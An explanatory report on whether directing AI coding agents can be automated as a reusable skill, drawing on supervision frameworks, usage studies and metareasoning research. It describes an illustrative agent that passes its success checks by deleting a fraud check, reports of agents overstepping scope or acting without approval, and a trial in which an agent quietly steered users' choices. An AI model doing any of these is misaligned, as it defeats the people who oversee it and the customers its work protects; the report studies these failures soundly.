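# Whether the human role of directing AI agents can be automated as a reusable skill

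## What directing an agent involves, and what a skill is

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It acts through tools, receives the result and acts again. A chatbot's user has to act on its answers, whereas an agent opens files, runs programs and makes changes itself, sometimes for hours. The user directs the agent by choosing its tasks, setting its constraints and reviewing its output. Agents can also load skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for particular kinds of task. The question is whether directing could itself become a skill that an agent applies to its own work.

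For example, a developer at an online shop might choose to fix a payment page that rejects some foreign cards before dealing with forty other faults and requests. She asks a coding agent to repair the page without touching stored card details, prices or refunds. She tells it the work is done when a test purchase with a foreign card goes through, the existing tests still pass, and no file outside the checkout folder has changed. The agent reports success, and all her conditions hold. She still reads the changes, and sends the work back because the agent got the purchase through by removing the billing address check, which was there to stop fraud.

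She directed the agent by picking the job, saying what must not change, defining "done" and judging the result. She left nearly everything else to the agent, including which files to open and how to make the repair. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) regards this as unavoidable, because instructions in ordinary language leave a great deal open, so anyone who delegates a task also hands over many of the decisions about how to do it.

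The agents discussed here have two parts, a model and a harness. The model produces text, including requests to open a file or run a test. The harness is the software around the model that runs those actions, supplies the tools and enforces the permissions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its own coding product the same way, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Sebastian Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* also uses "harness" for the scaffold that manages context, tools and control flow.

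If the job had been bigger, the developer might have given it to an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among other agents and follows up on it. One agent could reproduce the fault while another wrote the repair. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Here that is the developer, who in turn works for the shop. With an orchestrator, the shop's wishes would pass through both the developer and the orchestrator before reaching the agent that edits the file.

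### The stages of supervision

Engineers studied this kind of work long before language models and called it supervisory control. A person sets an automatic system going and adjusts it now and then, while a computer does the continuous controlling. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), written with power plants, aircraft and robots in mind, compares the supervisor to a manager whose staff turn general directives into detailed actions and report back in summary. It divides the supervisor's work into five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience. Feedback between the steps works at three speeds. Small adjustments happen almost at once during monitoring, an intervention that leads to new instructions takes longer, and lessons reach the next plan only after a long delay.

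Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, asked how well this scheme fits coding agents. They observed 19 developers, each with at least three years' experience, working on a task from their own project for about 40 minutes with their usual agent while thinking aloud. Each developer then heard an explanation of Sheridan's steps and drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers built a first framework from eight of these sessions and compared it with each of the remaining eleven, dropping one stage and adding one loop. The final framework has seven stages.

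| Stage | What the developer does | What follows | Part of directing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits and success criteria, and revises them until they match the intent | Monitor or Wait | Constraining |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning and changes as it works, sometimes adding a prompt | Review, or back to Plan if something is badly wrong | Reviewing, early |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Monitor or Review | None |
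| Review | Reads the code, runs tests, tries the feature, often several times over | Teach, Manual Fix, or the end of the task | Reviewing |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Monitor or Wait, then Review again | Constraining |
| Manual Fix | Makes the correction by hand | Review | None: this is the task itself |
| Update Assets (optional) | Records a lesson in a file that later sessions will use | The next task's Plan | Constraining, in advance |

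The participants had just heard about Sheridan's steps when they drew their diagrams, so the similarities between the two schemes prove little. The differences are more interesting. A plan in plain language already serves as the instruction, so the first round of instructing is now part of planning. Review is now separate from monitoring. One developer explained the separation by saying that a plan cannot capture everything she or he intends, so the agent guesses at the rest, and the guesses become visible only in the finished work. The missing fraud check is one such guess. Learning has also changed, from something the supervisor did in Sheridan's scheme to a lesson these developers put into a file for the agent.

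Choosing hardly appears in the table because Park and colleagues required every participant to arrive with a clearly defined goal that would fit the session. The framework therefore begins after someone has picked the job. It provides good evidence about constraining and reviewing, but almost none about how the developer at the shop should choose among her forty-one items.

The researchers then applied the framework to 102 long Reddit threads about coding agents. In an initial sample of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 excerpts about supervision, of which 366 concerned Review, 230 Update Assets and 204 Plan. These counts reflect what people discuss, in threads selected for having a lot of such discussion, and don't measure hours spent. The threads do show that some developers already hand parts of directing to machines. Some had one agent check another's work and send it back until nothing was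 left to correct. Another ran a retrospective at the end of each milestone, in which the agent edited or wrote skill files for future projects.

### How a skill works

A skill in this technical sense is a folder with a file called SKILL.md in it. Anthropic devised the format and published it as an open standard in December 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, found the specification "deliciously tiny" and also heavily under-specified. The file opens with a name and a description, and below them the author may write whatever seems useful. An invented skill for directing work at the shop might look like this:

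```
---
name: directing-checkout-work
description: Ranks open faults and requests for the checkout team and sets limits on each job. Use when choosing what to work on next or when a job touches payments.
---

Ranking the backlog
1. Put first anything that stops a customer from paying.
2. Run scripts/rank.py. It orders the rest by customers affected
   per week, divided by estimated days of work.
3. Take the top item only. Before starting, write one line
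   that defines "done".

Stop and ask a person when
- the repair would change card data, prices or refunds;
- the repair would remove a check that used to run;
- the same test has failed three times;
- the top two items score within 10% of each other.
```

The format's documentation, Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, limits the name to 64 characters and the description to 1,024, and requires the description to cover what the skill does and when to use it. The model receives only these two fields at the start of a session, and they take up about 100 tokens per installed skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). The rest stays on disk. When the developer asks what to repair next, the model compares her request with the descriptions, finds a match and reads the body of the file. The body mentions a script, so the agent runs it, and only the output, a ranked list, enters the model's working context.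 The agent then follows the remaining steps.

A skill helps only if the agent matches the task to the skill's description. "What should I fix next?" is an easy case because the request resembles the description. The second half of the invented skill is harder to match because the moment to stop and ask comes in the middle of a job, when nobody has typed anything. If the agent did not load the skill at the start, the rule about removing checks has no effect.

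*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, formally defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R), a definition that fits more than one file format. The applicability condition C takes what the agent observes and its current goal, and returns yes or no. The policy π maps observations and the history so far to the next action or to another skill. The termination condition T determines when to stop, and R is the interface by which an agent or a program calls the skill. In the example, the description serves as C, the numbered steps are π, "take the top item only" belongs to T, and the name is part of R. The definition also distinguishes skills from tools, plans and memories. A tool is a single operation with no decisions inside it, a plan usually serves one session, and a memory stores what happened rather than how to act.

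Since π may call other skills, the definition does not rule out a skill that only chooses and supervises others. But the goal is an input that C and T both take as given, and no part of the tuple produces one. The invented skill can work out which repair helps the most customers per day of work. A person chose that measure, rather than revenue or complaints from the shop's largest client, before writing the file.

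Skills of this kind are unusual so far. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) examined 238 SKILL.md files from popular code repositories. About three quarters contained instructions for carrying out a task, but 77% gave the agent no way to ask for human feedback, and 67% had no guardrails against attempting something inappropriate or impossible. The percentages come from an automatic detector, and only about 80% of the problems it flagged were real. Some skills, such as one for converting spreadsheets, also may not need human feedback. Even with these caveats, people writing skills have mostly explained how to do a task without including when to stop.

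### Three readings of the question

Whether directing can become a reusable skill depends on who does the writing, and on whether anyone writes at all.

A person might write down her own routine for the agent. The skill format was made for this, and Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares a skill to an onboarding guide for a new employee. The agent then applies her judgement when she is not watching. She can pass on only what she can articulate. For example, she knew that the fraud check mattered, but it did not occur to her to say so until the check was gone.

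Or the agent might write the skill itself. Anthropic's designers say they hope agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own, and Claude Code already keeps notes for itself based on the user's corrections, separate from the instruction file that the user writes. An agent that has sent back three repairs because they deleted checks could add the rule about checks without being told. It could also draw the wrong lesson and keep applying it. Jiang and colleagues report early results from the SkillsBench benchmark, in which skills that people had written or checked raised agents' success rates, while skills the agents wrote themselves slightly lowered them.

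The remaining possibility is to train the judgement into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model picks sensible jobs and notices suspicious repairs as an experienced engineer does. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a "meta-controller" already learns by trial and reward which goals to hand to lower-level policies. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, count this as delegation within a single agent. Jiang and colleagues' definition also allows for trained judgement, because π can be a learned controller. The difference is considerable for the shop, though, because the developer can read a SKILL.md file, delete a line and copy the result to another project, but she can't do any of this with judgement stored in the weights.

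An answer to one reading of the question does not settle the others. A rule for ranking faults on a payment page can be written in a few lines. A sense of which research idea will succeed may be hard to write down but learnable through training, or the reverse may be true.

### Competence and authority

If the ranking skill came to pick better jobs than the developer does, measurements could show that the agent was competent at this part of directing. Somebody would still have to grant the agent the authority to decide what the shop works on. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind include this in their definition of delegation, which involves assigning authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome as well as splitting a task into pieces.

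Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts for failures of delegation. They excluded cases in which an agent was simply unable to solve a problem and kept complaints about conduct, such as exceeding the requested scope or taking consequential steps without approval. The remaining 4,367 posts show that such failures occur and take many forms, but not how often they occur, since people post about what annoys them. Mittal and colleagues also cite work by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret", which reports that users often regret that an agent overstepped its authorisation even when they rate the final output a success. At the shop, this would be an agent that repaired the payment page and then did a good job of rewriting the refund code, which nobody had asked it to change.

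Authority can itself be delegated. The shop could let an agent choose what to repair within a monthly budget, and the agent would then be entitled to choose. That entitlement would still come from the shop's decision. The agent's record is a reason for making that decision but cannot replace it. Delegated authority also becomes harder to track as it passes from agent to agent. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misreading of the shop's wishes at the top reaches the bottom unquestioned.

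Sheridan and Hennessy concluded in 1984 that supervisory control systems "can never be completely closed", since the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals. Orchestrators now set subgoals routinely, so the claim is outdated as a description of what machines can do. It has held up better as a claim about authority, because a person can keep the power to set subgoals without setting each one. Sheridan and Hennessy also observed that the reasons for a decision lie one level up in the hierarchy. For example, the agent edits a file because the developer wants foreign cards to work, and she wants that because the shop's owners want the sales. An agent could take over several of those levels and still be working toward an end that the owners chose.

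In practice, much of this depends on the harness. A line in a skill that forbids refunds is advice to the model, and one developer in the Reddit threads complained that such advice could be "quietly deprioritised once context fills up". A permission rule in the harness blocks the action regardless of how the model treats the advice. Even in the harness, approval has begun to be automated. According to Anthropic, interactive terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where a separate classifier model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that go beyond the scope of the task. The user still gets a prompt when an action matches a rule she has written to require one.

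## Who decides what in 400,000 coding sessions

Approving single actions is a small part of directing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives a rough idea of how people and agents divide the rest, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session and about 20% of the execution decisions, so people mostly decided what to build and the agent mostly decided how.

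All of these sessions were interactive. A person typed a request, Claude worked on it, and the person typed again. A typical session had about four of these rounds, and Claude took around ten actions per request, such as reading a file or running a command. A little over half of the sessions were spent writing, fixing or testing code. The rest were spent running software, exploring or planning, analysing data and writing documents.

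### Counting decisions

Only a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts. It listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which language to use, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude, which gave two numbers per session, the user's share of the planning decisions and the user's share of the execution decisions.

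The developer at the online shop made three of the four planning decisions: she chose to repair foreign card payments, defined "done", and put card details, prices and refunds off limits. Claude made the fourth when it removed the billing address check to get the purchase through. She made one of the five execution decisions by keeping Claude inside the checkout folder, and Claude made the other four by choosing the files, code, tests and commands. She would have made 75% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, close to the average.

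In this example, the shares also depend heavily on how decisions are sorted. Removing the address check could equally count as a choice of what code to write, which would raise her planning share to 100%. The tally also gives that decision the same weight as the choice of a file to open, although it was the reason she sent the work back. Her choice among forty-one faults and requests counts as one decision at most, because she made it before she typed anything. The seven-stage framework of supervision has the same gap.

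Anthropic checked its classifiers against automatic logs and a stronger model. The stronger model agreed with the classifiers on most sessions, but that is a modest standard, and two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic's researchers warn that many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably, which limits the use of human labels as a further check. The 70% and 20% are best read as a rough ratio, though the gap between them is wide enough that it would remain even if many sessions were misclassified.

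### What good directing looks like in a transcript

The same study rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The classifier based each rating on how precisely the user frames directions, what the user asks Claude to verify, and whether the user tends to correct Claude or the other way round. The rating doesn't depend on job title. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the month-end case it mishandles.

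These signals are the closest the data comes to an observable description of good directing. Two of them look easy to write down, since the accountant could put her reconciliation rules and list of checks into a SKILL.md file and use it again next month. Her correction is harder to package, because she recognised the faulty case only when she saw the output. She can add a rule about that case, but it won't help with the next faulty case. None of the three signals bears on whether the script was worth writing.

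Expertise correlated with success. The strictest measure, verified success, required the classifier to judge that the user had achieved the goal and to find at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved change in the project's history) or the user's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if it contained strong evidence of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

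| Outcome | Novice sessions | More expert sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and up) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and up) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and up) |
| Failed with no code written, after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

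Experts might bring easier or better-defined work, so Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated users in software occupations from everyone else. The differences in the table remain after these adjustments. Most of the gain comes between novices and intermediate users, who have a working grasp of the subject. A software background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, software workers reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

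This makes it hard to write one general skill for directing agents. The accountant contributes knowledge of reconciliation, while a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses in contracts would require different knowledge. A skill that told an agent to "be precise and verify the result" would copy the style of the accountant's instructions but omit the reconciliation rules that made them useful.

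The measurements are also partly circular. Asking Claude to verify things raises a user's expertise rating, and a passing test raises the chance of verified success, so a user who asks for tests will tend to score higher on both, even if the code is no better. The looser measure depends less on such signs and still shows a gap (77% against 91–92%), but it also comes from a model reading the same transcript.

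Experts' and novices' recovery rates in troubled sessions are also hard to compare. Anthropic estimates that the work in experts' troubled sessions was worth about twice as much as the work in novices', which suggests that experts get stuck on harder problems. Harder problems should lower the experts' recovery rate and make their advantage look smaller than it is. But novices who get stuck on routine problems may be unusually weak users, which would make the advantage look larger, and the figures can't separate the two effects.

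A transcript also doesn't show what happened to the code afterwards. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, cites work by Baumann and colleagues in which only 44% of agent-written code ended up in final commits. Discarded code isn't always a failure, since developers throw away drafts, but a session can look successful in the transcript even if little of its code is kept.

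Experts also got more work out of each request. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and a typical expert prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of the difference in actions comes from who the users were and what they were working on. After Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, while the raw number of actions more than doubles.

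An agent can take many actions after a precise instruction or after a vague one that leaves it to work out the plan, so a long chain of actions alone isn't a sign of good directing. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, more than in a typical expert session.

### Approvals, interruptions and plans

Users can also direct an agent by allowing or stopping its actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with every action automatically approved in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops).

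Anthropic explains that new users approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This fits both trends, but Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may be people finding the setting they wanted. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And users who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it, so the averages don't show how any one person changed.

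Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% were because the user had changed the requirements. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

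Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so one part of directing, knowing when to bring in a person, is already partly in the model's weights. But Anthropic concedes that Claude may ask needless questions or fail to ask necessary ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Most single actions are routine, so even careful users would approve many of them. Still, the contrast supports the split between planning and execution, and it is more direct evidence because it is based on what users clicked rather than a model's interpretation of a transcript.

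Limited time is one likely reason for the difference. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring whole pipelines of agents. Someone working this way can still read a plan but not every change.

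### Professional developers at close range

Observing developers directly gives a different impression of execution. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years' professional experience. "Vibe coding" means trusting the agent's code without reviewing it carefully.

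Eleven of the 13 developers were building or changing something, and the other two were only debugging. All eleven controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan the agent had drafted, and one had the agent polish their own plan. They gave the agent work in small pieces, with a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once.

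Nine developers, all working in their own field, reviewed every change. Three doing unfamiliar work did not necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour instead, and two of them refused software packages the agent tried to install. The last developer wrote his own code and used the agent to explain the system to him.

This need not conflict with users making only 20% of execution decisions, because the two studies count different things. When a developer reads a change and lets it stand, the developer has reviewed it, but Claude still decided what code to write. We can therefore infer little from the 20% figure about how closely people check the work. The samples differ too, since Huang and colleagues chose experienced professionals and Anthropic included anyone who used the product.

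A broader sample of sessions suggests that correcting the agent is common outside that group. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding-agent sessions, uses a model to sort users into types from their transcripts. The most common type, even in vibe coding sessions (36.7%), is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output.

In the survey, 28 developers called agents suitable for following a well-defined plan and two called them unsuitable. For high-level planning, 13 called them suitable and 23 unsuitable. For business logic or work that needs knowledge of the field, two called them suitable and 15 unsuitable. Twelve respondents volunteered that agents could not replace human expertise or decision making, and nobody claimed that they could. The other 87 did not raise the matter, so their views on it are unknown. But Huang and colleagues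 recruited from the contributors and followers of AI software projects, who should be more willing than most to hand over decisions.

Some of these opinions will be out of date. The survey ran from August to October 2025, and complaints that agents struggled with complex changes or old code were about the models of that time. Other reasons don't depend on how competent the agents are. One respondent reviewed everything personally because "I am responsible for all code and deliverables". A better model would not remove that responsibility, although an employer could assign it differently.

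Some developers had already put part of their control over agents into reusable form. Eighteen survey respondents gave their agents standing rules that set out project specifications and general guidelines, but they still judged the results themselves.

### Who decided and who could have

A user's share of the planning shows who made the decisions, but not what would have happened if Claude had made them. The share would be the same whether the developer at the shop chose the payment page because she had read the customers' complaints and Claude had not, because she was better at choosing, or because the choice was her job.

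Anthropic's February study has some evidence that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. In the longest 0.1% of turns, the time Claude worked before stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic bases its inference on the fact that this time grew smoothly, without jumping when a new model came out. The inference is plausible for long stretches of execution, but the evidence is much weaker for planning, because an agent can work for 45 minutes on a goal that somebody else chose.

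The share of decisions attributed to users may also overstate how much they decided. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with a randomised trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Fifty practitioners of causal inference analysed data with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. They faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

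The participants chose the agent's preferred option on 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. Both options were defensible, so they did not necessarily decide badly, but the agent's preferences, which were assigned at random, determined most of their analysis. More than half nevertheless rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they justified their choices.

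Anyone reading such a transcript would see an analyst choosing an option and could reasonably credit the analyst. Claude Code users are often in the same situation, because Claude stops most often to offer them a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). Some of the 70% is therefore probably Claude's own preferences, approved by a user. We can't estimate how much from the trial, because its agent argued for one side on purpose, and a user who arrives wanting foreign cards to work did not get that goal from the agent.

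To test whether the agent could have made the user's planning decisions, an experiment would withhold those decisions, let the agent make them, and compare the results. *SWE-Together* (2026) provides part of the setup by rebuilding recorded sessions as tasks in which a simulated user can respond after each of the agent's turns. The simulated user stays silent by default but can clarify, redirect the work or add a requirement. Running the same tasks with the simulated user silent throughout would show how much those interventions contribute, though the real user's opening request would still set the goal.

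*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) lets people replay their own sessions with other agents. Of 16 users who tried it, 12 learned that a smaller, cheaper model would have been enough. These replays change the agent while imitating the user's steering. Testing whether directing can be automated would require the same kind of comparison, but with different steering and the same agent.

Anthropic's count of 400,000 sessions also excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of the total. This includes "headless" use, where a user or a program submits a single prompt and Claude runs to the end, and use through software development kits, which often build Claude Code into automated pipelines. Including these runs might lower the human share of planning, because Claude has to settle whatever the prompt leaves open. It might also raise that share, if the person who wrote the pipeline fixed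 the goals, limits and tests beforehand. The exclusion matters for this report because people are most likely to have written down reusable instructions for directing Claude in these automated runs.

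## Metareasoning: programs that choose their own computations

Whoever sets up an automated run usually decides beforehand how much work the agent should do, what it should check and when it should stop. A program can also make these choices while it runs, and the theory of how it should do so is called metareasoning. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they were likely to improve a decision. Good had chess programs in mind. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory around 1990, in their article "Principles of Metareasoning" and book *Do the Right Thing*.

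A chess program has time to explore only a small fraction of the possible lines of play. Choosing a move is its object-level problem, and choosing which lines to explore, and for how long, is its meta-level problem. Cox and Raja, in *Metareasoning*, add a ground level beneath both, which is the world where the moves take effect. For the coding agent at the online shop, the ground level is the shop's code and website. The object level is working out a repair, and the meta-level is deciding whether to run another test, try another approach or hand over the work.

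The meta-level also needs information about how the reasoning is going, which Cox and Raja call introspective monitoring. An early example is Meta-AQUA, a program that tried to explain unusual events in stories and kept a record of its reasoning. When an explanation failed, it used the record to find the cause and set itself learning goals. Developers do something similar for an agent when they write a lesson into a file after a bad session.

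### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald treated a computation as an action like any other, with a cost and an expected benefit. Thinking changes nothing in the outside world except that time passes, so it can only pay for itself by leading to a better action:

value of a computation = expected value of the best action after it − value of the best action now − cost of the computation

Suppose the agent at the shop has two drafts of the payment repair and values each by the extra profit it would bring, in hundreds of dollars. Draft A is a modest change worth 10. Draft B would accept more kinds of card but relies on a feature that the shop's bank may not support. It is worth 14 if the bank supports the feature and 4 if not. The two cases are equally likely, so B is worth 9 on average. Without further work, the agent should choose A.

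A test purchase would settle the question about the bank. Half the time B is worth 14 and the agent takes it; otherwise it takes A, which is worth 10. The expected result is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, which is 2 more than A alone, so the test is worth running if it costs less than $200, including computing time and delay.

The test is useful only when its result changes the choice. If A were worth 15, it would be the better choice whatever the test showed, so the test would be a waste however little time it took. Liu (1999), in a summary of a chapter of *Do the Right Thing*, gives the same two reasons not to compute: the time lost outweighs the gain, or the result can't make a difference.

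An unreliable test is worth less. If the test purchase gives the right answer only 80% of the time, B is worth 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 4 = 12 on average after a pass and 6 after a fail. A pass happens half the time, so the expected result is 11 and the test is worth 1 before costs. At 60% reliability, B is worth only as much as A on average after a pass, so the test is worth nothing.

Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, perfect information is worth 2, so if each test costs 0.5, the agent should average at most four tests. A particular run can take more than four, because results that cancel out leave the agent as unsure as it was at the start.

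Hay and colleagues show by example that it isn't always optimal to give each check a fixed priority, as a skill might. One option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal chances, another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. Finding out what either uncertain option is worth subtracts 0.2 from the program's total. If the known option is very poor, the program should investigate the −1.5/1.5 option first. If the known option is worth 1, it should start with the other uncertain option, although neither uncertain option has changed. A written checklist for reviewing an agent's work is therefore an approximation at best, since the most useful check depends on the alternatives.

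Programs that control their own search in this way have beaten conventional ones at board games. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, report that their Othello program soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function to judge positions, so the advantage came from how they searched. Hay and colleagues modified a Go program and tested it against its usual search method on a small board, where at its best it won 64% of the games. The rule for when to stop searching depended on a penalty for each simulated game, and the researchers found a good value by trying several.

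### The regress of controllers

The arithmetic about the two drafts was itself a computation, which required the agent to estimate what B might be worth and how likely each outcome was. It might have spent 3 on these estimates to decide whether to run a test that could gain at most 2. It could first work out whether the estimating was worthwhile, but that is another computation, which may not be worthwhile either, and so on. Thorstad (2022) discusses this as a regress of higher-order decision problems. Lin (2014) points out that people do stop at some point in daily life, and asks what makes it rational to stop there.

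The regress is also a practical problem because, as Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, choosing the best computations is often harder than the original task. Designers therefore stop the regress at some level, and what they lose depends on which level they choose.

The simplest method is to assume that the program can do only one more computation before it acts, which makes the value of each computation fairly easy to estimate. Hay and colleagues call this the myopic policy and prove that whenever it goes on computing, the best policy would too. However, it can stop too early. For example, a single test with 60% reliability was worth nothing in the choice between A and B. But if the agent runs two such tests with independent errors and both pass, B's average value rises to about 10.9. Running the first test, and the second only if the first passes, is worthwhile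 if each test costs less than 0.16, but the myopic policy never runs the first test because that test is worth nothing by itself.

Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise, a "blinkered" policy that considers any number of computations but only about one option at a time. It would find the plan with two tests, and in simulations with 25 options it did much better than the myopic policy. But it can't plan a series of computations that switches between options.

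Another method is to do most of the metareasoning in advance. Russell and Wefald precompiled parts of it so that their program could quickly estimate what a computation would achieve. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) instead has a program learn a control policy, which it then only has to apply. The learning method uses the fact that the true value of gathering information lies between the one-step estimate and the value of perfect information.

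Some lines in a skill file are precompiled metareasoning in this sense. Under the invented skill for the shop, the agent stops and asks when the same test has failed three times. The skill's author judged that a fourth attempt is seldom worthwhile, so the agent doesn't have to work this out again. The rule takes almost no computation to apply, but it was written for the faults its author had in mind, and on an unusual fault it may stop the agent when the next attempt would have succeeded. A learned policy has the same weakness when new problems differ from those in its training.

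Russell and Subramanian go further by changing what the designer optimises. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine and in the same kind of environment. Russell explains in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, and that one of them, or a small group of equivalent ones, does better than the rest. This ends the regress because the program doesn't have to justify each of its deliberations. It may contain a lot of metareasoning or none, as long as it performs best overall.

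Bounded optimality does not guarantee a good decision in any single case, and someone still has to find the program. Russell and Subramanian constructed such programs for a simple class of machines, which they illustrated with an automated mail-sorting facility. They also warn, using Daniel Dennett's example of how a philosophy department admits PhD students, that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. For agents, the nearest practical equivalent of constructing such a program is an outer loop that rewrites an inner loop's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. The resulting instructions could work well even if a human reader can't learn much from them about why.

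### Language models as controllers

Researchers have recently built similar controllers for language-model agents. In the system described by Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, a controller directs workers, which may be single model calls or whole coding agents. The controller goes through the same cycle each time:

1. Assess: it updates a short account of what the run has established.
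2. Propose: it lists possible next pieces of work, without being told the remaining budget, so that expensive ideas also make the list.
3. Evaluate: it weighs the proposals against the remaining budget and picks one.
4. Dispatch: it writes the workers' instructions and chooses which earlier results they see, or it stops and submits a stored result.

The controller's calls come out of the same budget as the workers', so its deliberation has to help more than the extra worker calls would have. Dahal and colleagues compared it with an agent that had the same workers and call budget but made each control decision in a single step, from the full history of the run. On ProgramBench, where agents reconstruct programs, the separate controller passed 71.5% of tests with GPT-5.5, against 63.7% for the simpler agent and 58.0% for OpenAI's Codex. It also scored higher in all 12 comparisons across four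 benchmarks and three models, by about four points on average. We can't tell from this comparison which part of the design helped, since the two agents differed in memory as well as in the staged decisions. With small budgets, the overhead sometimes made results worse, as one would expect from the regress.

This controller was not trained; the model follows prompts to go through the stages, and its Evaluate step is a judgement in words rather than a calculation. In effect, Dahal and colleagues wrote down a general routine for steering work and showed that agents can benefit from it on quite different tasks. This is some of the best evidence so far that part of directing agents can be a reusable skill.

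Other systems learn the control policy. *MetaCtrl* (2026) trains a controller to steer a reasoning model whose weights stay fixed, with a reward that accounts for both correct answers and the amount of reasoning. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains an orchestrator to divide work between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one. During training, the orchestrator learned where the stronger model was worth its price. The cheap model's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems but fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks. The orchestrator also finished in about 27 steps, versus 36 for one trained by a standard method.

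Stopping has received less attention. The May 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no system in its collection that trained an orchestrator's decision to stop. The systems stopped after a fixed number of steps or when something external, such as an answer checker, ended the run. The survey describes this gap as easy to fill by adding a stop action and training it with a penalty for continuing.

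Telling language models what each task is worth doesn't necessarily make them allocate effort well. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with visible point values and one token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. In the 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and the effort it received was −0.48, so later questions got much less. The correlation between points and effort was only 0.11, and close to zero in the shorter exams. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it toward the questions worth more points.

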